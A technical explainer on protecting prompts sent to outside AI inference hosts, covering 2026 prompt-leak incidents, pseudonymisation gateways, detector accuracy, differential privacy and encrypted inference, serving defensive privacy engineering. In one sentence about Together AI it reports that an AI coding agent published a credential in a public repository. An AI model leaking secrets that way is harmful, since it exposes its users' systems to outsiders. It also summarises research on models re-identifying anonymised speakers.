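# Treating AI inference as an untrusted service: protecting the data sent and validating the answers

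## What the host of an AI model can see, and why it may be treated as hostile

Inference means running a trained AI model on an input to get an output. Large models need expensive graphics processors, so most organisations rent inference from another party, called the inference host. When a company's software uses a model to summarise a contract or answer a complaint, it usually sends a prompt over the internet to the host, which runs the model on its own machines and sends back an answer.

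The host of an AI model can ordinarily read the whole exchange. Encryption protects the prompt in transit, but a standard model computes on readable data, or plaintext, so the host must decrypt the prompt before the model can start. The customer's privacy then depends on how the host behaves and how well it secures its machines. The customer also cannot directly see which model wrote the answer or whether anyone changed it. In the autumn of 2026, researchers and several hosts disclosed a series of cases in which prompts had ended up with intruders, with resellers or in a host's own logs, sometimes in breach of an explicit promise.

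### The path of one request

Suppose a law firm's program asks a model to summarise a client's letter. Its request contains the letter, an instruction, the name of the model and an access key. Many customers send such requests to a router, an intermediary that forwards each request to one of several hosts. In *OpenRouter and AI supply chain (in)security*, Rašić (2026) describes one such router, OpenRouter. The customer names a model and may state a preference for the cheapest or fastest host, and OpenRouter picks from more than 80 providers, which together serve more than 600 models.

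Transport encryption, the kind that secures web banking, protects the request only between the law firm and the router. The router has to read the request to find out which model the customer wants, and often to convert the format or count the text for billing. It then opens a second encrypted connection to the next company. Someone tapping the cable on either side learns little beyond the size and timing of the messages, but the router has the letter in plaintext.

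A prompt may pass through several companies before it reaches the host that runs the model. McDaniel (2026), in *Dragos Canary Study*, traces one from a laptop to a router, then to a marketplace seller who won the request on price, and then to the host. Every company on the way can see the entire prompt and response. (McDaniel works for GitGuardian, which sells software that stops secrets from entering prompts, but the point follows from how the connections work.) Such traffic can also be sold. Dexter (2026), in *Исследователь купил 6 ТБ данных Anthropic Claude с китайского LLM-маршрутизатора*, reported on a researcher who bought six terabytes of traffic to Anthropic's Claude models from a Chinese router and found that it contained access keys to systems at Xiaomi, Huawei and government bodies.

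At the host, a front-end server ends the last encrypted link, checks the access key and puts the request in a queue. It may also run a filter for abuse. Any of these steps can write the request to a log, and hosts have ordinary reasons to keep one, such as debugging, billing disputes and security monitoring. An engineer, a contractor or an intruder with an engineer's password can then read the request weeks later if they can open the log. According to TrustList's *Together AI says a leaked credential exposed stored prompt samples*, an AI coding agent published a credential in a public code repository, and an outsider used it to download stored samples of customers' prompts from Together AI, a large host, and then tested the secrets found in them.

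Then the text reaches the model. Software splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with its number in a fixed list. This offers no secrecy, because anyone with the list can turn the numbers back into text. The model converts each token's number into a long list of numbers and passes these lists through a series of layers, each of which transforms the output of the one before. The lists passed between layers are called activations. After the last layer, the model produces a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again to get the next one, so a basic system needs about 500 passes to produce a 500-token answer. Many services send each token to the customer as soon as it is generated.

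The host keeps some intermediate results for earlier tokens in the graphics processor's memory, in a store called the key-value cache, to avoid recomputing them. The cache is derived from the prompt and can outlast the request, because the host may reuse it when a later prompt opens with the same words. Kang (2026), in *Formally Verified ZDR AI Inference*, points to research on leaks between customers who share such a cache, and gives the example of one user's medical-record request leaving entries that affect the next user's response.

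Meanwhile, an administrator of an ordinary server can read its memory, and so can an attacker who has taken over the server. The answer then travels back through the same companies, each of which decrypts it and could change it before passing it on.

### Two kinds of host and three things a customer may want

Cryptographers distinguish two kinds of untrusted party. An honest-but-curious host runs the agreed computation correctly but tries to learn the customer's data. A malicious host may also deviate from it, for instance by running a cheaper model or editing the answer. Both terms describe behaviour, not motive, and "host" here includes anyone who has broken into the host's machines. A well-meaning company is therefore hostile for the customer's purposes if there is an intruder on its front-end server.

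Some protections work only against a host that follows the protocol. A scheme might hide a prompt from such a host but leak it to one that sends back malformed results and watches how the customer's program reacts.

A host can threaten the customer's confidentiality, integrity and availability, the three traditional concerns of computer security. Confidentiality means that nobody else learns the prompt or the answer. Integrity means that the answer is the unaltered output of the promised model, produced from the customer's own prompt. Availability means that the answer arrives in time to be useful. An honest-but-curious host threatens only confidentiality, while a malicious host threatens all three.

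Encryption limits what a host can learn, and checks can expose a wrong answer, but neither can force the host to answer. If the host switches off its machines, the only remedy is another source of answers, such as a second host or a small model in the customer's own office. A router that can fall back on hosts run by a dozen companies provides excellent availability, but it also gives all of them a chance to read the customer's data.

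### The Dragos canary study

For a long time it was hard to find out whether hosts and routers read prompts, because reading leaves no trace that a customer can see. The security company Dragos tested this with canary tokens, which are unique fake secrets whose use reveals that someone has read the text containing them. HD Moore, the company's chief research officer and the creator of the widely used penetration-testing tool Metasploit, published the results on 19 November in *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026).

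From July to November, the team sent about two million prompts to widely used AI services. Each prompt contained a web link and credentials that appeared in no other request, including access keys to empty accounts at Amazon's cloud service, AWS. If somebody opened a link or tried a key, the team could look up which prompt had carried it, when, and by which route. The team also traced about 2,000 routes between customer and model.

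The study found intruders at three hosts, and The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026) gives the most detailed account. The earliest break-in dated from mid-July, and none of the three companies knew until Dragos told them. In the largest break-in, attackers took every request that the team sent during a few short windows in late October, including about 200 AWS keys. They tested some keys within hours, searched the accounts for more secrets and tried to create users to keep their access, making tens of thousands of calls to Amazon's systems in all. The host had rejected some of the stolen requests before any model ran, so the attackers must have been copying traffic as it arrived, before it reached the model or any cleanup that follows. The data stolen from the other two hosts included requests marked for zero data retention (ZDR),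 a provider's promise not to store prompts and responses after it has served a request.

Other data leaked without a break-in. On one marketplace that sends each request to the cheapest seller, some sellers offered models at very low prices, then logged and collected the requests they received. They appeared to be individuals on home internet connections. One, using a Mac in France, took passwords from two prompts and typed them by hand into a login for one of the team's servers. The same machine then tried several AWS keys, one of which the team had sent through a different router. That router had been forwarding part of its traffic to the marketplace without telling customers, and has since told Dragos that it stopped. McDaniel adds that several hundred of the traced routes ran through a system that nobody could identify, and that one seller inserted about 1,000 hidden tokens into every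 prompt. Inserting tokens goes beyond honest-but-curious behavior because the model no longer receives the prompt as the customer wrote it.

The largest leak by volume involved a Chinese AI lab, which Dragos did not name at first. Between July and October, according to The Hacker News, the lab's systems opened the links planted in over half of the test prompts the team sent to its models, and in about two-thirds of those marked "no data collection" or zero data retention (ZDR). The visits came on a schedule, two or three days after a request, regardless of which router had carried it. Prompts sent to American hosts that resell the lab's models led to the same visits. The lab was the only thing all these routes had in common, which is good evidence that it was receiving the text.

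These findings are best read as a lower bound, because a canary reveals only readers who act on the bait. It misses anyone who just stores the prompts or trains a model on them. The two million prompts also don't give a rate of theft for the industry, because Dragos chose where to send them. A login with a stolen key is stronger evidence than a visit to a link, since a stranger who logs in has clearly read the prompt and means harm, whereas software can visit a link for routine reasons. One large American provider kept returning to a link for more than two months after a single request to its search service. This shows that the provider had kept the link, but the visits may have come from an ordinary web crawler.

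### How the companies responded

OpenRouter responded on 22 November with *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026), which announced that the company had removed three providers, withdrawn ZDR eligibility from 125 endpoints (an endpoint is one provider's entry point for one model), in some cases as a precaution, and notified all potentially affected customers. The company found no breach of its own systems. It is adapting Dragos's method to run its own ongoing tests and is checking network paths for hidden forwarding. It did not name the three providers, and Cornelißen (2026), in *Dragos*, points out that neither company has said whether they are the three that Dragos found breached.

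Three hosts published notices of their own. Together AI's notice concerned the stored samples, which came mostly from four days in June and July. Phala, which sells inference inside protected hardware, reported that an attacker had taken over a server lacking its full defences and could read requests while the server processed them. Novita admitted that a routing error had sent some requests for MiniMax models to MiniMax's own service, which Novita's customers had not expected.

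Reuters identified the Chinese lab as MiniMax on 26 November, according to Le Monde Informatique's *MiniMax visé par des soupçons d'exposition de données, Apple retire Talkie* (2026). *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (anoni.net community, 2026) summarises the explanation MiniMax had published two days earlier. A security monitoring system had extracted links from some forwarded requests, including ZDR requests, stored them in security logs and automatically opened some. MiniMax switched the mechanism off on the forwarding paths it had confirmed, deleted the stored links, and found no sign in the requests it checked that prompts or responses had reached third parties.

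That explanation covers only part of the evidence. A scanner working through stored logs would account for the automatic visits and even the long delay, which 송 (2026), in *OpenRouter, 미니맥스 프롬프트를 제3자가 읽은 정황에 ZDR 표시 뗐다*, puts at 40 to 130 hours. But twenty-four days after one prompt, somebody posted its link in a chat on Feishu, a Chinese workplace app, and six devices in Beijing and Shanghai opened it within two minutes. Dragos had disclosed only the first eight characters of that link, so whoever posted it must have had a copy of the prompt. Someone also tried to download private code repositories mentioned in the prompts, and this happened only with this lab's models. *MiniMax data exposure warning* (The News International, 2026) notes that MiniMax commented on neither the posting nor the download attempts. Atlas Cloud, an American company that resells the models, stopped its traffic to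 MiniMax and told customers to treat any secret they had sent to three of the models as compromised.

### The Fireworks AI breach

A breach at Fireworks AI, a host that serves tens of thousands of customers, exposed real conversations rather than bait like the canary prompts. *Notion-AI-Chats beim Fireworks-Angriff erbeutet* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that on 23 October an attacker broke into a cloud company that ran development machines for Fireworks. A day later the attacker used that access to reach the machines and take secrets, datasets and incomplete model weights. Fireworks linked the attack to a group that resells stolen access to language models. *Fireworks AI Breach Exposes Notion AI Chat Transcripts* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports that this was the company's second disclosed incident.

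One of the customers was Notion, which makes software for notes and documents. It used Fireworks partly to classify its users' AI chats for a feature called Insights. Notion's *Fireworks AI incident* (2026) gives the dates. On 2 November Fireworks reported the theft of a small amount of data, which on inspection turned out to be only synthetic test data. Notion disconnected its systems the next morning and deleted all its data at Fireworks on 4 November. On 6 November Fireworks wrote that the attackers might have customer data after all. The final dataset, which Fireworks confirmed on 8 November, contained chat transcripts from fewer than 1% of Notion's workspaces. Most of the transcripts were not labelled with an author or workspace.

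Fireworks had promised Notion by contract to keep no data, but Notion found during the investigation that Fireworks had kept some. The people whose chats leaked had dealt only with Notion, and Notion's deletion on 4 November came eleven days too late to help them. The missing labels make the authors somewhat harder to identify, but the contents of a transcript can still reveal its author. Notion advised affected customers to replace any password or key they had pasted into a chat.

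### What a zero-data-retention promise still achieves

ZDR is still useful if the host honours it, because the host then stores less text that could be stolen or misused, as happened in several of the cases above.

| Case | How the text escaped | Would a ZDR promise, if kept, have prevented it? |
|---|---|---|
| Together AI | An outsider downloaded stored prompt samples | Yes, there would have been nothing to download |
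| Fireworks AI | An attacker took chats that the host had retained | Yes |
| MiniMax | A monitoring system saved links and opened them later | Yes for the saved links, though a system could still open links on arrival |
| Marketplace sellers | Sellers read their own request logs | Only if the promise bound the seller |
| Largest Dragos breach | Attackers copied requests on arrival | No |

The promise also gives the customer a legal claim and the router a standard for expelling hosts. OpenRouter customers can require it for each request with the setting `provider.zdr`, and can set `provider.data_collection` to `deny` to exclude hosts that may store data. Only opting out of training is weaker, because it excludes hosts that train on prompts but not those that just store them.

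A zero-data-retention (ZDR) request reaches the host in the same plaintext as any other, with a flag attached, and the host's software can still write it to disk. The customer sees the same answer either way. Kang objects that these arrangements state a policy but give users no evidence that the software handling their requests enforces it. The flag also binds only the first company that receives the request, and it does not bind an intruder. "A privacy flag doesn't help when the attacker is already inside," Moore wrote. Laws are also hard for customers to verify. China's rules for generative AI services forbid providers to retain identifiable usage records unlawfully or pass them on, but they cover only services to the public in mainland China, and a customer abroad could not see a violation.

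### The design rule

A customer who cannot see what happens at the host should build a system that stays safe whatever the host does. The system should send only protected data and treat every answer as untrusted input.

The natural place to apply this protection is a local gateway, a program the customer runs to protect each request before it leaves and check each answer when it returns. For the law firm, protecting the request could mean removing parts of the letter, replacing the client's name with a stand-in, encrypting the text so that the host can process it without reading it, or sending it only to hardware that prevents its operator from seeing the data. These methods differ enormously in strength and in the resources they require. All of them protect the request before it reaches the first company on the route, so it no longer matters much how many companies handle it afterward.

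The other half of the rule is to treat a model's answer as untrusted input. It comes from web programming, where a careful developer never passes text from a user's form straight into a database. If the answer contains a command, the gateway should check the command before running it, and if it contains a payment amount, another source should confirm the amount. These checks are worthwhile even if the host is trustworthy, because models also make mistakes without tampering.

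### When the assumption costs too much

Every protection has drawbacks. Replacing names with stand-ins can remove context that the model needs, computing on encrypted text is slow, and each check on an answer takes time. For much work, these drawbacks outweigh any plausible loss from going without protection. A company that wants a translation of its published press release gains nothing by hiding it. The same goes for open-source code and for most questions that a person would happily type into a search engine. But a task that seems harmless can still expose secrets, because AI agents assemble their own prompts and may include a configuration file that contains a password.

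Treating the host as hostile also adds little protection when the host already has the data. If a firm keeps its email and documents with a cloud company, disguising them before that company's model reads them protects mainly against extra copies in new logs. A direct contract with the company that runs the model, with no router or reseller in between, is then a reasonable compromise. Dragos calls this the smallest exposure available from an outside service, although it found in its tests that large American providers revisited links too.

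Some material is too sensitive for any outside host. A model on the customer's own machine avoids the need for one, provided the software actually runs there. Ollama, a popular free program for running models locally, also has a cloud mode that sends the work elsewhere. According to the anoni.net community, the cheapest complete machine on Dragos's list costs $6,950, and Dragos advises that self-hosting makes sense for most teams only for the most sensitive work. Taiwan's 2023 government guidelines similarly bar staff from giving confidential or personal information to generative AI, but allow closed models on the government's own premises, depending on the material's classification, once someone has confirmed that the environment is secure.

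Even where full protection is not worthwhile, it takes almost no effort to keep passwords, access keys and private links out of prompts, and to check an answer before a program acts on it. Keeping those secrets out of prompts would have saved many of Notion's customers from having to replace their credentials.

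## Deciding what to send and replacing sensitive text

The local gateway first shrinks the request. This works with any host, because the host still receives ordinary text and needs no special software.

The customer first lists the fields the task needs and removes the rest. If the remaining text is too sensitive to send, or if disguising it would spoil the answer, the task goes to a model on the customer's own machine. Otherwise, the gateway replaces the sensitive details with stand-ins that only the customer can map back to the originals (pseudonymisation). Removing unneeded fields comes first because replacement software misses some sensitive details, which would then be sent with the rest of the text.

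### One letter through the gateway

Suppose the law firm receives this letter from a client:

> Dear Ms Okafor, Northmoor Bank wrote to me on 3 June 2026 about my account, 40817726. It wants £18,400 within 28 days. I have been off work since my heart operation on 12 May and cannot pay it all at once. Please reply for me. Daniel Marsh, 7 Mill Lane, Otley, 0113 496 0182

The firm wants a model to draft a reply that asks the bank to accept payment in instalments and states the deadline. The draft needs the client's name, the bank, the account number, the sum, the date of the demand and the 28 days. It does not need the address, the telephone number or the operation, and the firm's template can supply Ms Okafor's signature.

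The gateway then looks for sensitive details in what is left. *SurrogateShield* (Jathanna, 2026) describes a gateway that does this in three passes. Pattern matching finds items with a recognisable form, such as dates and card numbers. A language-processing model then looks for names, places and organisations, and a second small model checks the doubtful cases. The later passes are necessary because names such as "Daniel Marsh" have no fixed pattern to match. In a test on a program that turns résumés into profiles, *Redacting Personal Data* (2026) found that patterns alone missed every name not known in advance. The fastest detector that caught everything in that test took about 13 milliseconds, compared with nine seconds for the model call, so the delay is no reason to skip detection.

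Next the gateway chooses stand-ins:

| In the letter | Sent to the host | How the gateway reverses it |
|---|---|---|
| Daniel Marsh | Peter Holt | Looks it up in the mapping |
| Northmoor Bank | Eastvale Bank | Looks it up in the mapping |
| 40817726 | 59302148 | Decrypts it with a local key |
| 3 June 2026 | 24 April 2026 | Adds 40 days |

Within a conversation, Daniel Marsh must always become Peter Holt, and no other client may become Peter Holt. In *Veil-Then-Reveal*, Elmahallawy, Shaaban and Carroll (2026) choose each replacement name with a secret key that changes every session, so that the host cannot use the names to link this week's letter to last week's. For account numbers, they use format-preserving encryption, which turns a string of digits into another of the same length.

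The mapping is as sensitive as the letter and stays on the firm's machine. Jathanna's gateway stores it in a separate encrypted file for each conversation. The gateway also keeps two copies of the conversation, one with real names for the user's screen and one with stand-ins for the host. If it kept only one copy, it would send the host the real names restored in the first answer when the user asked a follow-up question.

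The host receives this:

> Eastvale Bank wrote to Peter Holt on 24 April 2026 about account 59302148. It wants £18,400 within 28 days. He is off work and cannot pay it all at once. Draft a reply that asks for instalments and states the deadline.

The model writes a letter on behalf of Peter Holt and gives the deadline as 22 May 2026. A lookup table would have no entry for that date because it was not in the prompt. The gateway instead adds 40 days to every date in the answer, which gives the correct deadline of 1 July, 28 days after 3 June.

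Names need more care because the model may change one to "Mr Holt" or misspell it. Jathanna's gateway first replaces exact matches, then parts of names, then near matches. *PromptGraph* (2026) describes a stricter rule for systems that use coded placeholders. The system restores a placeholder only if its identifier is in the local table and passes further checks, and it leaves rewritten or invented placeholders alone. The strict rule is safer for legal letters, since a loose match can put a client's real name where it doesn't belong. With either method, someone has to check the restored text before it goes out.

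Many tools replace names with labels such as [PERSON_1] rather than realistic fake names. Jathanna found that prompts with realistic names stayed closer in meaning to the originals, scoring 94.9% on a similarity measure against 81.6% for labels. That measure compares prompts, though, so it is only weak evidence about the quality of the answers. If the tool fails to restore the original names, a reader is also more likely to notice "Dear [PERSON_1]" than a wrong name such as "Dear Mr Holt".

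*Reversible Pseudonymisation of Documents Sent to External LLMs* (Beskorovainyi, 2026) tested restoration on summaries and replies that two small models wrote from protected documents. Only one label across 760 English answers failed to turn back into the right value, but in Russian, where names change their endings, about 5% of the name labels failed. The models also invented labels, mostly for organisations that the document never named, and no gateway can restore those.

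### Where stand-ins break the task

The 40-day shift worked because the task only needed a count of calendar days. If the bank had allowed ten working days instead, the deadline counted from Wednesday 3 June would be 17 June. Counting from the stand-in date, Friday 24 April, the model would have to skip the bank holiday on 4 May and would reach 11 May. The gateway would convert that to Saturday 20 June, and the client would reply three days late.

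Elmahallawy and colleagues measured how disguised dates affect a small model, using 97 files with two dates each. When they replaced each date independently, the dates stayed in the right order in only 54% of cases, and the model never computed a correct new date. Shifting all dates by the same amount always preserved the order, and the model computed the new date correctly in 98% of cases. But because the model still had today's real date, it confused past and future, getting the tense right in 5% of cases, compared with 73% for the original dates. Shifting today's date as well raised this to 77%. For a legal deadline, it is simpler to compute the date locally and leave the arithmetic out of the request.

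Replacing place names can cause similar trouble. If the gateway swaps the English town of Otley for a Scottish one, the model may apply Scots law, which has different time limits for debts. The gateway can avoid this by sending "England" instead of the town. But a request for pharmacies near a client's home needs a more precise location. For such requests, Jathanna's gateway changes the house number by between two and eight, which keeps the answer useful but reveals the street. If the message mentions topics like abortion or domestic violence, the gateway replaces the entire address.

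A detector can also remove text the model needs, such as the numbers in a sum it has to explain. *Utility-Preserving De-Identification for Math Tutoring* (2026) tested Presidio, a widely used open-source detector, on tutoring conversations. Only about a quarter of what it flagged was personal data, partly because it misclassified ordinary numbers in the exercises as identifiers.

### How often something slips through

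If a detector catches each identifier with probability r, independently of the others, it catches all n identifiers in a text with probability rⁿ. The chance that it misses at least one is therefore 1 − rⁿ.

If a detector catches each sensitive item independently with probability r = 0.98, a document with n = 20 such items comes out clean with probability 0.98²⁰, or about 67%. The detector misses at least one item in about a third of such documents. For 99% of them to come out clean, r would have to be 0.9995, or one miss in 2,000 items.

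The formula also shows why dropping fields comes first. Daniel Marsh's letter contains eight identifiers, counting the lawyer's name and both dates, so at r = 0.98 it has a 15% chance of leaking at least one. The shortened version has four, which lowers the risk to 8%.

Real misses are not quite independent, because they cluster in messy documents. Beskorovainyi's 1,000 UK test documents held about 26 sensitive values each, roughly half of them identifiers such as card numbers and half names, addresses or organisations. The best existing tool, GLiNER Guard, caught 95.4% of the identifiers and 88.9% of the other values. At those rates, the formula predicts that 88% of documents would keep some part of a value visible. The measured figure was 83.5%, because clustering leaves slightly more of the other documents fully masked. GLiNER Guard left a whole value readable in 86% of documents with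 typos and odd number formats, but in only 38% of those without. It sometimes masked a full name and then missed the same name in the signature, so a gateway should hide every repetition of any value it has found once.

A detector's measured recall, the share of personal data it finds, depends heavily on the test. *REDACT* (Vats, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) compared five detectors on 1,000 synthetic records in 25 languages and separated highly sensitive data, such as health and religion, from the rest. *Locale-Conditioned Few-Shot Prompting Mitigates Demonstration Regurgitation in On-Device PII Substitution* (2026) ran OpenAI's downloadable privacy filter on the 100 examples that come with it.

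| Detector | Test | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Presidio | Résumé program, *Redacting Personal Data* | 100% |
| Presidio | UK documents, Beskorovainyi | 92.5% of identifiers, 58.5% of names, addresses and organisations |
| Presidio | 25 languages, Vats and colleagues | 7% of highly sensitive data |
| OpenAI privacy filter | UK documents, Beskorovainyi | 95.7% of identifiers, 84.4% of names, addresses and organisations |
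| OpenAI privacy filter | Its own examples, *Locale-Conditioned Few-Shot Prompting* | 62.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25 languages, Vats and colleagues | 77% of highly sensitive data |

This gateway can't use a hosted model like Claude to find out what to hide, because it would have to send the raw letter to the host first. Beskorovainyi's tool combines two existing detectors with extra rules, and it left a whole value readable in 0.2% of the UK documents. But it was developed on documents from the same generator, and nobody has tested it on real ones.

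Detectors can score better on invented documents than on real ones. Elmahallawy and colleagues' system let through 2.9% of personal values in one synthetic collection, but 27% in 664 user prompts from the PUPA collection. A firm can measure its own detection rate, r, by marking up a few hundred of its letters by hand and counting the identifiers the detector misses. Until then, 0.9 is a more cautious guess than 0.98. At 0.9, the detector catches every identifier in only 12% of texts that contain 20.

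### Clean text can still identify a person

Even a perfect detector of names and numbers can miss details that identify someone. A letter from "the only vet in a village of 900, who is suing the parish council over a fallen oak" identifies its writer without a name. Details like these are called indirect identifiers, because each fits many people but the combination fits few. A well-known estimate from 2000 is that ZIP code, sex and date of birth together uniquely identify 87% of Americans.

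Recall hides this problem because it counts every detail equally, so a tool gets as much credit for removing a person's sex as for removing their date of birth. *RAT-Bench* (Krčo, Yao and colleagues, 2026) measured the remaining risk directly. It ran 12 anonymisation tools on synthetic texts based on US census records, then had a language model infer personal details from the output. A person counted as identified if the model recovered a direct identifier or narrowed the possible matches to fewer than five people. On average, 44% of people remained identifiable when the original text stated details in standard form, and 69% when it used unusual forms.

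Models that can search the web can also name the person. *AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) generated 822 interviews from public facts about real people, removed the direct identifiers, and asked models to work out who was speaking. The five strongest set-ups named the right person in 47% to 48% of interviews. Search helped, but three models named the right person in 15% to 28% of interviews without it, using what they had learned in training. When the six strongest set-ups with search gave a name with high confidence, it was correct 89% to 97% of the time.

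Wen and Li then masked all names of people, places and organisations in a sample of interviews that models had been able to identify. At least one model still identified 85% of these interviews. Replacing revealing details with false ones halved the average accuracy, though several models treated the contradictions as transcription errors. Instructions to respect privacy reduced accuracy more, but a hostile host would leave them out.

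These figures overstate the risk for an ordinary client, because Wen and Li chose people who had introduced themselves on Reddit and linked to pages about their work. When they tried to identify the speakers in 1,250 real interviews that Anthropic had published, they verified 43 matches (3.4%). Scientists are easier to identify because a description of a project leads to a publication. An earlier study identified 9 of 33 scientists in the same collection.

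The law firm can fix this by removing details of the story or making them vaguer, as well as replacing the names. The vet can become "a professional" and the parish council "a public body", as long as that doesn't change the legal question. Daniel Marsh's shortened letter would be hard to trace with a web search, but the bank could match the sum in it to its own records. Under the EU's data protection law, pseudonymised text remains personal data, so replacing the names doesn't free the firm from its legal duties.

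A local model can also rewrite the whole request to remove such clues. In Elmahallawy and colleagues' comparison on the PUPA prompts, one rewriting method cut the leaked values to 6.5%, but it kept only 62% of the original wording and needed six runs of the local model per prompt.

### Differential privacy and its parameter epsilon

Differential privacy offers a mathematical bound on what a host can learn, whatever else it knows. The gateway alters the text at random, so that the same output could have come from many different inputs. A random procedure M satisfies local differential privacy with parameter ε (epsilon) if, for any two inputs x and x′ and any set S of possible outputs,

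Pr[M(x) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) ∈ S]

Suppose the host thinks it equally likely that a letter concerns client A or client B. After it sees the altered text, the odds can favour one of them by at most e^ε to 1. With ε = 0 the host learns nothing. With ε = 1 it can be at most 73% sure, and with ε = 3 at most 95%. If the gateway protects each word separately, the ε values add up, so ε = 1 per word gives very weak protection for a whole letter.

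Treating any two texts as interchangeable would require so much noise that no meaning survived. Methods for text therefore often use a weaker version called metric privacy, which replaces ε in the formula with ε × d(x, x′), where d is the distance between the two texts in meaning. The host then struggles to tell Leeds from Bradford, but may easily tell a letter about debt from one about divorce. In practice, the gateway adds random noise to each word's list of numbers and picks the word nearest to the result. (The noise can also go into a model's activations, a method that belongs with scrambled prompts.)

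But the noise alters "not" and "within" as readily as "Marsh". Elmahallawy and colleagues compared five such methods on the PUPA prompts, using the settings their inventors had published. SanText+ kept 84% of the request but left 52% of the personal values readable. InferDPT left only 0.4% of the values readable but kept only 5% of the request. A third method used ε = 53.4, at which e^ε has 24 digits and the privacy bound offers no practical protection. Plain pseudonymisation left 27% of the values readable and kept 95% of the request, which is a better trade-off for a letter, although it comes with no privacy guarantee.

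### Hiding the real question among dummies

Another approach is to send the question largely intact, along with fake ones. *Ask in the Crowd* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) combines such dummy queries with metric privacy.

In the paper's example, a user asks about the highest salary for an embedded-software developer in the car industry with seven years' experience. The gateway splits the question into an opening, which ends at the word "Embedded", and a private ending. It adds noise to the opening and passes the noisy opening to a small local model, which generates several fake endings, such as one about an engineer in Bangalore. The gateway then adds noise to the real and fake endings, shuffles the complete questions and sends them all. It records the position of the real question, keeps its answer and discards the rest.

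The guarantee has two parts. The noise gives metric privacy with parameter ε, and the shuffling is supposed to strengthen the protection of the ending. With k dummies, two possible endings at distance c, and a small probability δ that the bound fails, Liu and colleagues derive the new parameter

ε″ = (1/c) × ln(1 + [(e^(cε) − 1) / (e^(cε) + 1)] × [8√(e^ε × ln(4/δ)) / √(k + 1) + 8e^ε / (k + 1)])

For large k, the privacy loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√(k + 1), so sending four times as many queries halves it. But the proof only works if k + 1 is at least 16 × e^ε × ln(2/δ). If δ is one in 100,000, that means about 875 queries at ε = 1.5 and about 3,900 at ε = 3. The experiments used between 9 and 49 dummies, too few for the proof to show that shuffling adds any privacy beyond what the noise guarantees.

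The noise does very little at ε = 3. An ordinary AI service accepts only words, so the gateway has to turn the noisy numbers back into words, and in one test only 18 of 20,199 tokens came out different. The host therefore sees the real question almost verbatim and is unsure only which of the questions is real. Any name in the real question is visible too, so pseudonymisation still has to come first.

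In attack tests, GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, picked out the real question 23% of the time when it was hidden among 9 dummies and 10% of the time among 29. Random guessing would succeed 10% and 3% of the time, so the dummies make the real question harder to find, but they protect it less than if an attacker could only guess at random.

Weak noise barely affects answer quality. At ε = 3, a model answered 72.6% of 500 real user questions correctly with or without the protection. Stronger noise reduces quality more. At ε = 1.5, with 29 dummies, accuracy at judging film reviews fell from 82% to 67% when only the last tenth of the text varied between queries, but only to 81% when the whole text varied.

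The larger drawback is that using 29 dummies means generating 30 answers. Reusing the key-value cache for the shared opening cut the time for 25 queries from 3.9 seconds to 1.0 when they had 80% of their text in common, but the host still has to generate every answer and would normally charge for each. The method suits a short, one-off question whose subject is sensitive. In a longer conversation, a follow-up about just one of the answers would show the host which question was real, and Liu and colleagues leave such conversations to future work.

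### Running the model locally, and how that fails

Some tasks need the real names, dates and places, and some stories are distinctive enough to recognize even after those details are replaced. The firm should handle both on its own machine, but even there, software may keep copies of the text.

*The Illusion of Local Privacy* (Ibrahim, Ikram and Salama, September 2026) tested whether programs that run models locally keep copies of prompts. The researchers put a unique code into each prompt and searched for it afterwards. LM Studio, a desktop program for running models, wrote prompts to a readable log by default, and the codes were still there days later. They stopped appearing after the researchers switched off the `logSensitiveData` setting and restarted the program. Ollama, another such program, left no such copies on disk and made no outside connections during 205 sessions, so the prompts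 stayed on the machine.

Prompts also stayed in the server's memory. llama.cpp, the engine inside many local programs, left 13 or 14 readable copies of a prompt in memory after answering it. After twelve users had taken turns on the same server, the researchers could recover prompts from eleven of them. A patch that wiped some of the memory removed 69% of the recovered text, but some text from the same eleven users remained. Moving part of the work to a graphics processor did not solve the problem. After the server program shut down, the researchers found no codes in the memory regions they examined.

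An attacker needs to be running software on the same machine to read that memory, which is a much smaller risk than using a stranger's server. Sharing a local server across an office is riskier. With conversation saving turned on in llama.cpp, a user with a valid access key could load another user's saved conversation in all 200 attempts. The server checked that the key was valid but not whether the conversation belonged to that user. A law firm that must keep two clients' cases apart should run a separate server for each team or leave saving off.

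The worst mistake is to open the server to the internet. On 4 July 2026, Ibrahim and colleagues counted 32,723 Ollama servers that anyone could reach, along with 1,221 running llama.cpp. Paganini (2026), in *The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem*, reported that Mysterium VPN, a company that sells privacy software, had found 36,769 exposed AI endpoints, of which only 2% had a login barrier at the web level. Strangers can try to exploit flaws like the one in llama.cpp on any server they can reach, though being reachable doesn't prove that a server leaks prompts. The firm should set the server to accept connections only from the machine it runs on or, if colleagues need it, from the office network with a password.

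## Computing on encrypted prompts

Some requests need the real names and dates, and the firm's own machine may be too small to run a model that could handle them. Homomorphic encryption can solve both problems. The firm encrypts the whole prompt, the host runs the model on it without decrypting it, and only the firm can decrypt the answer. An intruder at the host would find only encrypted data, called ciphertext.

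The main obstacle is speed. Al Badawi, Alexandru and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 20 systems that run language models on encrypted prompts and found encrypted inference roughly 10,000 times slower than ordinary inference. At that rate, a five-second answer would take about 14 hours. The fastest systems have since become much quicker but are still slow. All 20 use CKKS, an encryption scheme named after its four inventors that computes on approximate decimal numbers.

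### How CKKS hides a number the host can still use

A CKKS ciphertext is a pair, a and b. To encrypt a value, the customer multiplies it by a scaling factor and rounds it to a whole number m. The customer then picks a at random, adds a small random error e, and computes

b = m + e − a × s (mod Q)

Here s is the secret key, and "mod Q" means keeping only the remainder after division by a large number Q, the modulus. To decrypt, the customer computes a × s + b (mod Q), which leaves m + e.

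A toy version shows the arithmetic. Let s = 7, Q = 1,000,000 and the scaling factor be 100, so that 3.2 becomes 320.

| Step | a | b | Decrypts to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypt 3.2, with error +1 | 412,357 | 113,822 | 321, or 3.21 |
| Encrypt 1.5, with error −2 | 230,941 | 383,561 | 148, or 1.48 |
| Add the two ciphertexts | 643,298 | 497,383 | 469, or 4.69 |
| Multiply the ciphertext of 3.2 by 2 (encoded as 200) | 471,400 | 764,400 | 64,200, or 6.42 |

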